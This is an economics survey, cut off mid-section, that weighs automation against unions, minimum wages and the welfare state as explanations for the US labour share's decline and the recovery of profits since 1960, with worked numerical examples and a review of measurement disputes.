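# Technology and labour institutions as rival explanations of US labour and profit shares since 1960

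## What the labour share and profit share measure, and their path since 1960

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that workers receive as wages and benefits, and the profit share is the part that goes to profits. Economists long thought the split was nearly fixed. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1939 called the stability of the British and American labour shares "a bit of a miracle". Nicholas Kaldor later treated it as one of the basic facts of economic growth. Robert Solow suspected in 1958 that the constancy "may be an optical illusion", and later US data have supported him. The US labour share is now the lowest on record. Corporate profits shrank from the mid-1960s until about 1980 and have since climbed to record highs.

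Some economists attribute the changes in labour and profit shares to technology, above all automation. When firms use machines or software for tasks that workers did before, the income from those tasks goes to the owners of the technology. Others point to labour institutions, which are the laws, organisations and benefits that shape wage setting, such as unions, minimum wages and unemployment insurance. On this view, a growing welfare state increased workers' bargaining power and squeezed profits through the 1970s. Then unions declined, and a conservative retrenchment (cuts in benefits, minimum wages, top taxes and union protection from the late 1970s on) shifted bargaining power back to employers.

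In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2021) found more than 12,000 books, articles and papers from a single decade that mention both "labor share" and "decline". They concluded that the proposed causes, added together, explain the fall many times over. This is partly because researchers define the labour share and profit differently, so this section starts with definitions.

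### One firm, several shares

Here are the accounts of an imaginary furniture maker for one year. The example ignores sales and property taxes.

| | Thousand dollars |
|---|---|
| Sales | 1,500 |
| Wood, electricity and other bought-in inputs | −500 |
| Value added | 1,000 |
| Wages and benefits | −600 |
| Surplus before any charge for capital | 400 |
| Depreciation (wear and ageing of buildings, machines and software) | −120 |
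| Surplus after depreciation | 280 |
| Interest to the bank | −60 |
| Profit before corporate income tax | 220 |
| Corporate income tax | −45 |
| Profit after tax | 175 |

The firm's buildings, machines and software are worth 2,000.

Statisticians calculate the labour share from value added rather than sales, because adding up sales would count the wood in a chair twice, once when the sawmill sells it and again when the finished chair is sold. If workers receive 600 of 1,000 in value added, the labour share is 60%. Subtracting 120 of depreciation from value added raises the share to 600 out of 880, or 68%. Economists call the 60% a gross labour share and the 68% a net one, and both are correct.

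The term "profit share" is even less precise. Owners and lenders together receive 40% of value added before depreciation and 28% after it. Owners alone receive 22% after depreciation and interest, and 17.5% after corporate income tax as well. "Corporate profits" in the US national accounts correspond to the 22% figure, because they are measured after depreciation and interest but before corporate income tax. They can therefore fall in a year of high interest rates even if workers gain nothing, because more of the income goes to lenders.

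Unlike these figures, pure profit accounts for what the owners could have earned by investing elsewhere. It is what remains after paying the firm's workers and subtracting both wear and a normal return on all the capital the firm uses. If investors could earn 10% at similar risk in another business, the normal return on 2,000 is 200, and pure profit is 280 minus 200, or 80, which is 8% of value added. Interest is not subtracted again because it is already part of the return to capital. But nobody observes the normal return. If it is 14% instead, pure profit is zero, and if it is 5%, pure profit is 180, even though nothing in the workshop has changed. For this reason some economists prefer a more cautious name for the residual, such as Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's "factorless income". Grossman and Oberfield explain that it could be monopoly profit, a return on capital that statisticians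 have failed to record, or an error in the estimate of the normal return.

The rate of profit, finally, is profit divided by the value of the capital that earned it. For the furniture maker, with profit taken after depreciation but before interest and tax, it is 280 divided by 2,000, or 14%. It depends on the profit share and on the capital-output ratio, which is the value of buildings, machines and software divided by yearly output:

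rate of profit = profit share ÷ capital-output ratio = 28% ÷ 2 = 14%

If the firm needed capital worth 4,000 to do the same business, with every line of the table unchanged, the profit share would still be 28%, but the rate of profit would drop to 7%. At a normal return of 10%, the owners would make a pure loss of 120. So the profit share can rise while the rate of profit stays flat or falls, if firms need more and more equipment to earn their profits. Anyone who attributes the fall in the labour share to machines therefore has to explain what happened to both the profit share and the rate of profit.

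The labour share is also a poor guide to how well workers live. A little algebra shows why. Workers' pay is hourly pay times hours, and the value of output is price times quantity, so

labour share = (hourly pay ÷ price of output) ÷ (output ÷ hours)

The labour share falls whenever hourly pay, adjusted for the prices of what firms sell, grows more slowly than output per hour, so it can fall even while pay is rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives figures for American business between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026. Output per hour rose 20% and the price of that output rose 32.5%, so hourly pay would have had to rise 59% to keep the labour share constant. It rose 49%. The labour share therefore fell by about 6% of its 2017 level, although an hour's pay bought 9.5% more at consumer prices.

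The labour share includes executives' pay as well as ordinary workers' wages, so a chief executive's bonus raises it. Karabarbounis notes that compensation in the national accounts includes bonuses, severance payments and most exercised stock options.

### The path since 1960

The level of the labour share depends heavily on the sector and the definition. In the 2019 accounts that Karabarbounis sets out, employees received $11.4 trillion of the $21.5 trillion gross domestic product (GDP), or 53%. But GDP includes income that is hard to assign to labour or capital: taxes on production and the earnings of proprietors, the owners of unincorporated businesses. Karabarbounis prefers to exclude this income from the denominator, which raises the 2019 labour share to about 62%. The nine-point gap between these two reasonable measures is larger than most estimates of the entire historical decline,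 so labour shares can be meaningfully compared only within one series.

The one official labour share series comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and covers nonfarm business, about 76% of GDP. It excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, including owner-occupied housing. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the series from 1947 on, with a high of 66.2% in the fourth quarter of 1960. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began. The share thus fell 2.3 percentage points in the four decades to 2000 and 11.1 points in the 26 years since. Much of the later drop came before 2010, and the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since then.

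Starting in late 1960 slightly exaggerates the fall in the labour share. The US was then in recession, and profits usually drop faster than payrolls in recessions, which temporarily raises the labour share. Starting in a more typical quarter of the 1960s would show a smaller fall before 2000, but it would not change the fall after 2000, which matters most here.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts the latest reading of the labour share, for the third quarter of 2026, at 93.7 on an index where 2017 is 100. That is down 0.7% from the second quarter and 1.6% from a year before. These are percentages of the share, not percentage points. The Bureau also revised the second-quarter figure, so the new level cannot be found by taking 0.7% off the 52.8%.

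A second series divides the compensation of employees by gross domestic income, the sum of all incomes that production in the country generates. It is cruder because it counts everything the self-employed earn as non-labour income, and broader because it includes government and housing. In the national accounts, this share was about 56% in 1960, 58% in 1970, and roughly 57% in both 1980 and 2000. Some of the rise in the 1960s reflects farmers and shopkeepers becoming employees, so not all of it is a gain for labour. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

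This second series is lower than the official BLS series. The BLS raises its estimate of the labour share by attributing wages to the self-employed and by excluding housing, where nearly all income is capital income. It also excludes government, where nearly all measured income is pay, and this lowers its estimate.

Corporate profits before tax, after depreciation and interest, were about a tenth of GDP in 1960 and slightly more in the middle of that decade. They had fallen to 7 or 8% by around 1980. They then recovered unevenly, falling again around 2000, but by 2019 they had reached $2.5 trillion, or 11.5% of GDP, according to figures that Karabarbounis tabulates. Greg Ip of the *Wall Street Journal* calculated profits, presumably also before tax, as a share of gross domestic income instead. He found that they were 12.1% in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since 1950, as reported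 by the socialist news site WSWS (2026). That share has since risen to a record.

Interest rates were at postwar highs around 1980, which benefited lenders, so the low point in corporate profits exaggerates how badly capital as a whole was doing.

The unemployment rate, the percentage of the labour force without a job and looking for one, averaged 5.5% in 1960 and fell to 3.5% in 1969. Recessions raised it to 8.5% in 1975 and 9.7% in 1982. It fell to 4.0% in 2000, rose to 9.6% in 2010 after the financial crisis, and was 3.7% in 2019. The pandemic pushed it above 14% for one month in 2020. Berger (2026) reports a rate of 4.03% for November 2026 in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*.

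### Disputes over the size of the fall

Researchers have found five features of the national accounts that could create or exaggerate the measured fall in the labour share. Some weaken the evidence for a decline more than others.

The oldest dispute over measuring the labour share is how to count the income of the self-employed. A plumber who works alone earns money partly for labour and partly as a return on a van and tools, and no tax form records the split. The BLS assumes that proprietors earn the same hourly compensation as employees in their sector. If the plumber earns $60,000 for 2,000 hours of work in a year when employees get $35 an hour, this method gives $70,000 of labour income and −$10,000 of capital income. The main alternative is to assume that proprietors' income divides between labour and capital as it does in companies. At a company labour share of 60%, the plumber has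 $36,000 of labour income and $24,000 of capital income.

The choice of how to divide self-employment income affects the trend in the labour share as well as its level, because the self-employed now work a smaller part of all hours. If the BLS method credits them with too much labour income, the measured labour share falls as self-employment shrinks, even if no employee's bargain with an employer has changed. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Aysegul Sahin tried several ways of dividing the income in 2013. According to Grossman and Oberfield's summary, they found that roughly one third of the apparent decline came from the BLS method combined with the shrinking of self-employment. That estimate covers only the decline up to the time of the 2013 study, so it can't be assumed to hold for the decline since. Karabarbounis also prefers to assume equal labour shares rather than equal wages for the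 self-employed and employees, because many people accept lower pay to be their own boss. If they earned an employee's wage as well as enjoying that independence, they would be better off than employees, which seems odd as a general assumption.

Looking only at corporations avoids this problem, because they have no proprietors. Grossman and Oberfield find that the labour share in the nonfinancial corporate sector, which accounts for about half of GDP, still fell by a substantial 6 to 7 percentage points between the 1980s and the 2010s.

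Economists also disagree about whether to subtract depreciation from value added. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings, and firms have been buying more of them. If the furniture maker switches to equipment that ages quickly, its value added might rise to 1,080 and its depreciation to 200, while wages stay at 600. The gross labour share then falls from 60% to under 56%. The net share is still 600 out of 880, because all the extra output went on replacing equipment and left both wages and net profit unchanged.

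Matthew Rognlie, in 2015, and later Benjamin Bridgman argued that the net share is therefore the better measure of who gets what. The net labour share of nonfinancial corporations rose from 1940 to 1980 and then fell back, and its recent level is low but within its historical range. The gross share stayed fairly steady until 2000 and then fell below its historical range. Subtracting depreciation does not remove the decline, since by Grossman and Oberfield's reading both shares fell by 6 to 7 points from the 1980s to the 2010s. Karabarbounis is wary of the net share because statistical agencies estimate depreciation instead of observing it, which adds measurement error.

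Rognlie also criticised the treatment of housing. Statisticians count the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves as national income, nearly all of it as a return to capital. Most homeowners are workers, so it is odd to count this rent as a loss for labour. The objection is sound for measures that cover the whole economy, including employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income. But the BLS series has never included owner-occupied housing, and neither does the corporate sector, so housing explains none of the fall in the BLS series from 63.9% to 52.8%.

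The most radical challenge concerns software and research. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, used to subtract a firm's spending on them when calculating value added, as it does with electricity. It now treats that spending as investment. Suppose 100 of the 500 that the furniture maker spends on bought-in inputs goes on software. Under the old rule, value added is 1,000 and the labour share is 60%. Under the new rule, the 100 is not subtracted, so value added rises to 1,100 and the labour share falls to 54.5%. Because this investment has grown faster than GDP, the gap between the two calculations has widened year by year.

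In 2020, Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng rebuilt the labour share under the old accounting rules and concluded that the change in rules explains the entire decline. Grossman and Oberfield describe the same result more cautiously, saying that the rebuilt share is still rather low but well within the range of the past century. Andrew Atkeson found a similar pattern by counting as capital income only what corporations paid out to investors and in taxes, which treats all investment as a current expense.

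Counting software and research as investment probably does not explain away the fall in the labour share. Karabarbounis gives the example of an economy that produces $100, pays $60 to workers and leaves $40 of profit, of which firms reinvest $20. The ordinary labour share is 0.6. Excluding that investment from income raises the share to 0.75, but the owners still have the $20, in the form of assets that will pay them later. Likewise, a firm that spends $100 on software it will use for years has gained an asset, which the old accounting rules left out. On this reading, Koh and colleagues found that the missing income went into the returns on software and research, which is more a clue about causes than a reason to think there is nothing to explain.

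The remaining dispute is about owners who also run their firms. If the furniture maker's owner draws a salary of 100 one year and takes the same 100 as profit the next, the labour share falls from 60% to 50% even though the owner does the same job. US tax law has made this switch attractive. It has also encouraged firms with high labour shares to become partnerships, which removes them from the corporate figures. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated that such reclassification alone took 1.6 percentage points off the labour share of the corporate sector. That is about a quarter of the fall of 6 to 7 points, but the comparison is approximate because the 6 to 7 points exclude banks and other financial firms.

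Smith and colleagues found evidence that these profits are disguised pay. In firms whose profits pass straight to the owner's personal tax return, reported profits fall sharply once the owner retires or dies prematurely, whereas a return on machines should not depend on the owner's presence. They judged that as much as three quarters of such profit is labour income. Anmol Bhandari and Ellen McGrattan disagree, and treat it as a return on "sweat equity", the customer lists and reputation that an owner has built up by working. Paying employees in company shares raises a similar problem. Some of this pay enters the accounts as capital income, and the rest counts as labour income only when employees exercise their options, so the accounts understate pay while the practice is spreading.

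These corrections can't be added together, because the third of the decline that Elsby and colleagues removed comes from a series that includes the self-employed, the 1.6 points come from one that excludes them, and the software correction affects both. The corporate sector gives a fair lower limit for the decline, since it contains no proprietors and no imputed rent on owner-occupied homes. After the correction for owners' pay, the labour share there still fell by about 5 points by the 2010s, before the further losses of the 2020s. Getting a smaller decline would require treating software as an intermediate input, like electricity, rather than as investment.

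### The dates an explanation has to fit

The profit share began to recover in about 1980, but the official labour share did not fall sharply until after 2000. This twenty-year gap is possible because value added also covers lenders' interest and the replacement of worn-out equipment, as in the furniture maker's accounts. When interest takes a smaller share, profits can recover without labour's share falling. In the net figures, which exclude depreciation, the two turning points are closer together, with labour's share peaking around 1980 as the profit share reaches its low.

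The timing fits neither explanation neatly. If the conservative retrenchment of the late 1970s and 1980s caused the fall in the labour share, its effect took remarkably long to appear in the official series. If a wave of automation after 2000 caused it, something else must have squeezed profits before 1980 and restored them afterwards. Unemployment doesn't easily explain the fall either. It was about as low in November 2026 (4.03%) as in 2000 (an average of 4.0%), yet labour's share of nonfarm business income fell by about eleven points between those dates.

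## How automation changes wages, profits and employment

Most economists who blame technology for the falling labour share now model production as a set of tasks. Making furniture, for example, involves sawing boards, sanding them, keeping the books and answering customers, and either a worker or a machine can do each of these. In older textbook models, technology makes labour or capital more productive at every task without changing which of them does it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, find this unrealistic, since a welding robot replaces welders at welding rather than making them better at it.

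### Who does which task

Joseph Zeira built a theory of growth on this idea in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). In Zeira's model a firm uses a machine only if somebody has invented it and it costs no more than the worker it replaces:

cost of capital × capital needed for the task ≤ wage

The cost of capital is the yearly charge for interest and wear. If a sanding machine sells for $200,000 and the charge is 15% of the price, the machine costs $30,000 a year. A firm will buy it to replace a worker who earns $31,000 a year, but not one who earns $28,000. Zeira concluded that countries with high productivity, where wages are also high, adopt labour-saving machines that poorer countries do not.

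This rule makes technology and labour institutions harder to tell apart. If a union contract raises the sander's pay from $28,000 to $31,000, the firm buys the machine, so the contract causes the automation as much as the invention does.

In a model with automation alone, machines take over one task after another until the labour share reaches zero. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, list this among the shortcomings of the 1998 version and fix it by adding new tasks for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo also add new tasks. They arrange tasks on a line from N − 1 to N, with the tasks that suit workers best at the top. Capital does everything up to a point I, and labour does the rest. Automation raises I, while each new task raises N and pushes the oldest task off the bottom of the line.

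When I rises, the income from the newly automated tasks goes to capital and the labour share falls, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. Automation also cuts costs, so the firm can produce more and needs more labour for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks also raise productivity, but they increase the labour share (the reinstatement effect).

Horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced manual labour on American farms, and the labour share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Over the following decades, people and production moved into industry, where the labour share was higher. It rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories created jobs for machinists, repairmen and clerks. More recently, software has replaced some office work and created jobs for app developers and database designers.

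New tasks need not keep pace with automation. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) describes one stabilising force: automation makes labour cheaper to use, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to create new tasks for workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's later accounting for US industries, the displacement of workers by automation and their reinstatement through new tasks roughly cancelled out from 1947 to 1987, but displacement has been well ahead since. A near balance can explain a stable labour share, but not the profit squeeze before 1980. For changes in tasks alone to explain that squeeze, new tasks would have had to outpace automation.

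### A hundred tasks

If an economy has 100 tasks that each always receive 1% of all spending, and workers do 65 of them, the labour share is 65%. If machines then take over five of the workers' tasks, the labour share falls to 60%. The average wage is the labour share times output per worker, so output per worker must rise by 8.3% (65/60 = 1.083) to keep the wage unchanged. If it rises by less, the average wage falls.

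Output rises that much only if the economy can add enough capital. In the table, workers are assumed to cost 30% more than machines in the five tasks before the change, and every starting value except the labour share is set to 100.

| | Before | No new capital | Wage unchanged | Capital at a constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 65% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Capital stock | 100 | 100 | 120 | 127 |
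| Output per worker | 100 | 100.8 | 108.3 | 110.7 |
| Cost of a unit of capital | 100 | 115 | 103.3 | 100 |
| Average wage | 100 | 93 | 100 | 102.2 |

With no new capital, firms must spread the existing machines over 40 tasks instead of 35. Output barely grows, machines become expensive to rent, and the wage falls by 7%. If savers supply any amount of capital at the old price, the capital stock grows by 27% and the wage rises by 2.2%. A rise of just over 3.3% in the cost of capital is enough to make workers worse off.

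The effect on wages also depends on the size of the cost saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that "so-so technologies" such as automated customer service, which are barely cheaper than the people they replace, threaten wages more than brilliant machines do. If workers cost only 5% more than machines in the five tasks, the wage gain in the last column shrinks from 2.2% to 0.4%, while the labour share falls by the same amount as before.

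In the example, capital's share rises from 35% to 40%. This share is the surplus before any charge for capital, like the 400 in the furniture maker's accounts. The extra five points pay for wear on the new machines and a normal return on them. Competition among firms keeps pure profit at zero throughout, so a rise in pure profit needs some other cause.

The table also assumes that displaced workers find other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory determines only the total wage bill. How a fall in that total divides between lower pay and fewer jobs depends on the labour market, which they leave out. Nakamura and Zeira do include unemployment, by assuming that workers who lose a task to a machine spend one period looking for another job. In the example, 5 of every 65 workers, or 7.7%, would be out of work for that period. Nakamura and Zeira prove that this unemployment shrinks towards zero over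 time, because the number of tasks that people do must grow faster than machines take them over. The proof assumes that the labour share never falls to zero, which they admit is an assumption about the future. In this theory, a burst of automation raises unemployment temporarily, so joblessness that lasts for a decade suggests another cause, such as wages that do not adjust.

### Cheaper machines and the elasticity of substitution

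Machines can also become cheaper without taking over any new task. In 2014 Karabarbounis and Neiman argued that the falling price of investment goods had reduced labour shares around the world. Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how strongly firms shift between labour and capital when their relative price changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula for the labour share, slightly rearranged, shows why:

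labour share ÷ capital share = T × (wage ÷ cost of capital)^(1 − σ)

T stands for the tasks that workers do relative to those that machines do, and the wage and the cost of capital are per unit of work done. Automation lowers T, so it lowers the labour share whatever σ is. A fall in the price of machines changes only the ratio in the bracket. Suppose the labour share again starts at 65% and the cost of capital falls by a quarter, which raises the ratio by a third. If σ is 1.25, the exponent is −0.25 and the labour share drops to 63.3%. If σ is 0.8, the exponent is +0.2 and the labour share rises to 66.3%. Firms buy more machines in both cases, but with σ below 1 they don't buy enough to offset the lower price, so a smaller share of their spending goes to capital. If wages later rise, the labour share moves further in the same direction.

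Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries and found that labour shares had fallen more where investment goods had become cheaper faster. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, as Grossman and Oberfield recount. With that value, the roughly 25% fall in the world price of investment goods explains about half of the fall in the global labour share.

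Most other estimates are below 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite values of 0.4 to 0.7 for single firms and use 0.8 for industries. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate 0.92 for the United States and, much less precisely, 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. The figure is higher for industries than for firms because, when machines become cheaper, firms that use many of them can cut prices and win customers from other firms. Customers switching between industries could raise the figure for a whole economy further, but the effect would have to be large to raise it from 0.8 to 1.25.

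Grossman and Oberfield have further doubts about whether cheaper investment goods reduced the labour share. Investment goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, and the labour share did not fall. Countries that open up to trade get cheaper imported machines along with many other changes that affect workers, so the effect of the cheaper machines is hard to isolate. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short found that the correlation between investment prices and labour shares disappears with a different selection of data, or once the calculation allows for changes in interest rates.

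The best reply comes from Joachim Hubmer, who separated equipment, whose price has fallen sharply, from buildings, whose price has not. Labour shares fell more in industries that relied more on equipment, as expected if σ is above 1. But to extend this result to the whole economy, Hubmer has to assume that equipment and buildings combine into one kind of capital, which then substitutes for labour. Grossman and Oberfield object that it is just as plausible to combine equipment with labour first, which could reverse the aggregate result.

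Cheaper machines are therefore a weak explanation for the US decline if they only do work that machines already did, but a stronger one if the lower price makes it worthwhile to automate new tasks. If the sanding machine's price drops from $200,000 to $180,000, its yearly cost drops to $27,000, and even the sander earning $28,000 loses the job. This change in T lowers the labour share regardless of σ.

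### Counting automation with patents

Nobody records how many tasks machines take over each year, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the number from changes in labour shares. If an industry's labour share falls by more than wages and capital costs can explain, they attribute the rest of the fall to automation. They acknowledge that rising markups, or employers' growing power over wages, could produce the same unexplained fall. An independent measure would help. Patents cover every year and many kinds of machine, while counts of industrial robots cover only one kind, and the survey of factory technology that Acemoglu and Restrepo use as a check covers only 1988 and 1993.

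Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann read 560 US patents and marked each as automation or not, depending on whether it described a device that carries out a process on its own. They trained an algorithm on these examples and used it to sort about five million patents granted between 1976 and 2014. Automation patents rose from about a quarter of the total to about two thirds. They then matched the patents to the industries likely to use them and found that local areas more exposed to automation lost factory jobs but gained more jobs in services.

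Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous, Morten Olsen and Carlo Zanella studied only machinery patents, and counted as automation those in technical categories where words such as "robot" and "numerical control" appear unusually often. When the wages of low-skilled workers in a firm's markets rose by 1%, the firm's automation patents rose by at least 2%. This response is what Zeira's cost rule would predict, and it means that a long series of automation patents partly reflects past wages, including any effect unions and minimum wages had on them.

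Patents are a better guide to what inventors were working on than to what happened in workplaces. Grossman and Oberfield note that most technological improvements leave no written record. Factories may adopt a patented machine ten years after the patent's date, or never. A patent on a better robot for a weld that robots already do counts as automation, although the robot displaces no one. New tasks for workers, which can offset automation, mostly go unpatented. The law also changed in the 1990s, when US courts became much more willing to accept software patents. The rise from a quarter to two thirds is therefore good evidence that invention turned towards automation, but machines may have taken over tasks at a very different pace.

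### Automation and the return to capital

In the last column of the table, the owners of capital have 27% more capital and a larger share of income, but their rate of profit, the return on each unit of capital, is unchanged. Textbook growth models always produce this result in the long run, because a higher return encourages people to save and the new capital pushes the return back to its original level. For this reason, Jacobo (2022) objects in *Back to the Surplus* that automation "cannot account for the rising return of capital" in the United States.

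Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, avoid this result by dropping the assumption that savers will supply any amount of capital at the old return. Fortunes do not last: heirs spend them, businesses fail, and people die without passing their money on. In the model, every household has a 4.5% chance each year of losing all its wealth and having to start again from its wages. Somebody is always rebuilding, and people do that only if saving pays well enough. The more capital an economy uses relative to labour, the faster they have to rebuild, and the higher the return must be. In the simplest version, without economic growth,

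return to wealth = discount rate + 4.5% × 2 × net capital share

The discount rate measures households' impatience, and the 2 measures their reluctance to let consumption vary over time. Raising the net capital share by 10 percentage points adds 0.9 percentage points to the return.

Moll and colleagues then add enough automation to their model to raise capital's gross share from 34.5% to 43%, as happened between 1980 and 2014, with the same 30% cost advantage for machines as in the table. The return to wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%. The capital-output ratio grows by 15%, less than the roughly 25% needed to keep the return at 6.5%. Output per worker ends up 11% higher, but the average wage is 3% lower in 2020 and 1% lower in the long run. This result falls just to the left of the table's break-even column.

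The return on safe assets fell by about 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020, which seems to contradict the theory. Moll and colleagues answer that rich investors mostly own businesses, and the return on US business capital rose by 1 to 2 points between 1970 and 2020. Many investors also borrow, so low interest rates help them. Taking both business returns and borrowing into account, they estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 points since 1980.

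This calculation answers the objection that automation cannot raise returns, but it does not show that automation did raise them, because it assumes that automation caused the entire fall in the labour share. Moll and colleagues also point out that higher markups or lower taxes on capital would have had the same effect on returns, and their measure of the return on business capital would include any monopoly profit. Investment is a better way to distinguish automation from higher markups. Automation gives firms a reason to use more capital per unit of output, while a firm that raises its markup sells less and needs fewer machines. A rising rate of profit with a flat capital-output ratio would therefore be evidence against the automation explanation.

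### When a falling labour share raises wages

In Moll and colleagues' model, the average worker loses slightly from automation. Autor and Kausik argue that gains are more likely. They start from the identity behind the 8.3% rule and assume a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output. They prove that the labour share that yields the highest wage in such an economy depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual labour share is above that level, automation raises wages, because output grows by more than enough to make up for labour's smaller share.

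Using US data for 1954 to 2019, Autor and Kausik estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share (not one percentage point) raises the average wage by 2.4%. The labour share fell by about 0.1% a year over that period, which by this estimate added about 0.24% a year to real wages, or 16% of their total growth. In the eleven other countries, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which by the same estimate held wages back.

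The theorem is sound, but the estimate looks far too large. With an effect of 2.4, the same fall in the labour share from 65% to 60% would raise the average wage by about a fifth without any new capital. Output per worker would have to rise by about 30% because machines had taken over five tasks in a hundred. The problem is the production function that Autor and Kausik fit to the data. Their formula for the wage effect contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result depends on the units. A falling labour share raises wages when capital per hour is measured in dollars, which makes it a large number, but lowers them when it is measured in thousands of dollars, which makes it a small one, with the other fitted values unchanged.

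Acemoglu reaches a less optimistic result in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Wages there also rise in the long run as capital accumulates and new technology arrives, but when people save more, firms use the extra capital to automate more tasks. Wages then fall at first and later grow more slowly than they otherwise would.

Autor and Kausik limit their result to falls in the labour share caused by innovation or capital accumulation. They expect wages to fall directly, with no offsetting gain in productivity, if firms have instead used market power to take a larger part of the same output.

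## How unions and the welfare state change wages, profits and employment

In the automation models, firms compete for workers and pay the going wage, so there is nothing to bargain over. Real jobs are harder to replace. A firm that loses a worker has to advertise, interview and train, and a worker who quits may spend months looking. As long as the job yields more than the two sides could get without each other, both would accept any of a range of wages. Economists usually model the choice within that range with this rule:

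wage = outside option + worker power × (output − capital cost − outside option)

The outside option is what a worker would live on, or earn elsewhere, without the present job. The expression in brackets is the surplus from the job, what remains after paying for capital and matching the outside option. Worker power is workers' ability to get paid more than the outside option, measured here as the fraction of the surplus they get, from 0 to 1.

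### Dividing the output of one job

Suppose a job produces 100 a year, its machines cost 25 in wear and a normal return, and the worker would have 50 without the job. The surplus is the remaining 25. If worker power is 0.4, the worker gets 10 of that surplus on top of the 50.

| | Start | Higher outside option | Weaker worker power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Worker power | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
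| Surplus from the job | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Wage | 60 | 63 | 55 |
| Pure profit before tax | 15 | 12 | 20 |

Because output is 100, the wage is also the labour share in per cent. A rise of 5 in the outside option adds only 3 to the wage, since there is less surplus to divide. With worker power at 0.2 it would add 4, so benefits affect pay more where unions are weak.

The firm uses the same machines in all three columns. If they are worth 125, the capital-output ratio is 1.25 in each. If they also lose a tenth of their value each year, the rate of profit (after wear, before interest and tax) starts at 22%, falls to 19.6% with the better outside option and rises to 26% with weaker worker power. Bargaining therefore moves the profit share and the rate of profit together, whereas automation can raise capital's share of income without raising the return on capital.

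Unemployment benefits and any other support that people keep when they lose a job raise workers' outside option. The outside option also depends on the chance of finding another job and what it would pay, so workers can get a raise in a boom without any change in the law.

Unions mainly affect worker power. *Macroeconomic effects of regulation and deregulation in goods and labor markets* (Blanchard and Giavazzi, 2003) gives examples of what affects that power, such as the right to strike, closed shops (workplaces that employ only union members) and rules that extend a union's agreement to other firms. When US unions were strongest, members earned 15 to 25% more than comparable non-members, according to Grossman and Oberfield. That gap probably understates how much unions raised pay, because some non-union firms matched union contracts and others raised wages to keep unions out.

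Henry Farber and colleagues found that American states had higher labour shares when a larger percentage of their employees belonged to a union. The link remained when they considered only the membership gains that followed the legalisation of union organising in the 1930s and the government's support for unions in wartime defence plants. This makes it less likely that the link arose only because workers joined unions where they were already doing well.

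A minimum wage sets a lower limit on the pay that workers and firms can agree on. A minimum of 58 does not directly affect the worker who earns 60, but it raises the pay of 55 in the last column to 58. It can also improve the outside option of people who earn more than the minimum, by raising pay in the jobs they would otherwise take. *There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (Jacobo, 2023) adds that a higher minimum wage limits how far firms can play job seekers off against each other. Clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor have the opposite effect.

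### From profit per job to unemployment

In the standard theory of job search, which Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides developed, the firm's 15 of pure profit pays for recruitment. Advertising a vacancy costs money every month, and firms add vacancies until the expected cost of filling one equals the profit they expect from a filled job. If profit per job falls, firms post fewer vacancies and unemployment rises.

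The effect on unemployment can be large. In the example, the better outside option cuts profit from 15 to 12, so a firm can afford to spend a fifth less on finding each worker. Vacancies must then fill faster, which requires more job seekers per vacancy. Suppose unemployment starts at 5% and, as is commonly assumed, doubling the number of vacancies per job seeker lets people find work about 40% faster. Vacancies per job seeker then fall by 36%, the average job search takes 25% longer, and unemployment rises to 6.2%. If weaker worker power instead raises profit to 20, unemployment falls to 3.8%.

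These figures overstate the final effect because unemployment also affects the wages workers can bargain for. When jobs become harder to find, the outside option falls back from 55, which reverses part of the wage gain. Similarly, if workers have lost pay because their bargaining power fell, lower unemployment restores some of it.

The immediate effect of a stronger union on employment depends on what it bargains over. In Blanchard and Giavazzi's main model, the firm and its workers agree on both the wage and the number of jobs, so a stronger union gets a larger share of the profit without immediate job losses. If they agree only on the wage and the firm then chooses employment, more worker power raises unemployment at once. The difference matters for dating a policy's effects, since unemployment can respond years after profits do.

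### The dispute over unemployment benefits

Most American states normally pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. After the financial crisis, the federal government extended them to as many as 99 weeks where unemployment was high. The effect of these extensions is difficult to measure because high unemployment caused them.

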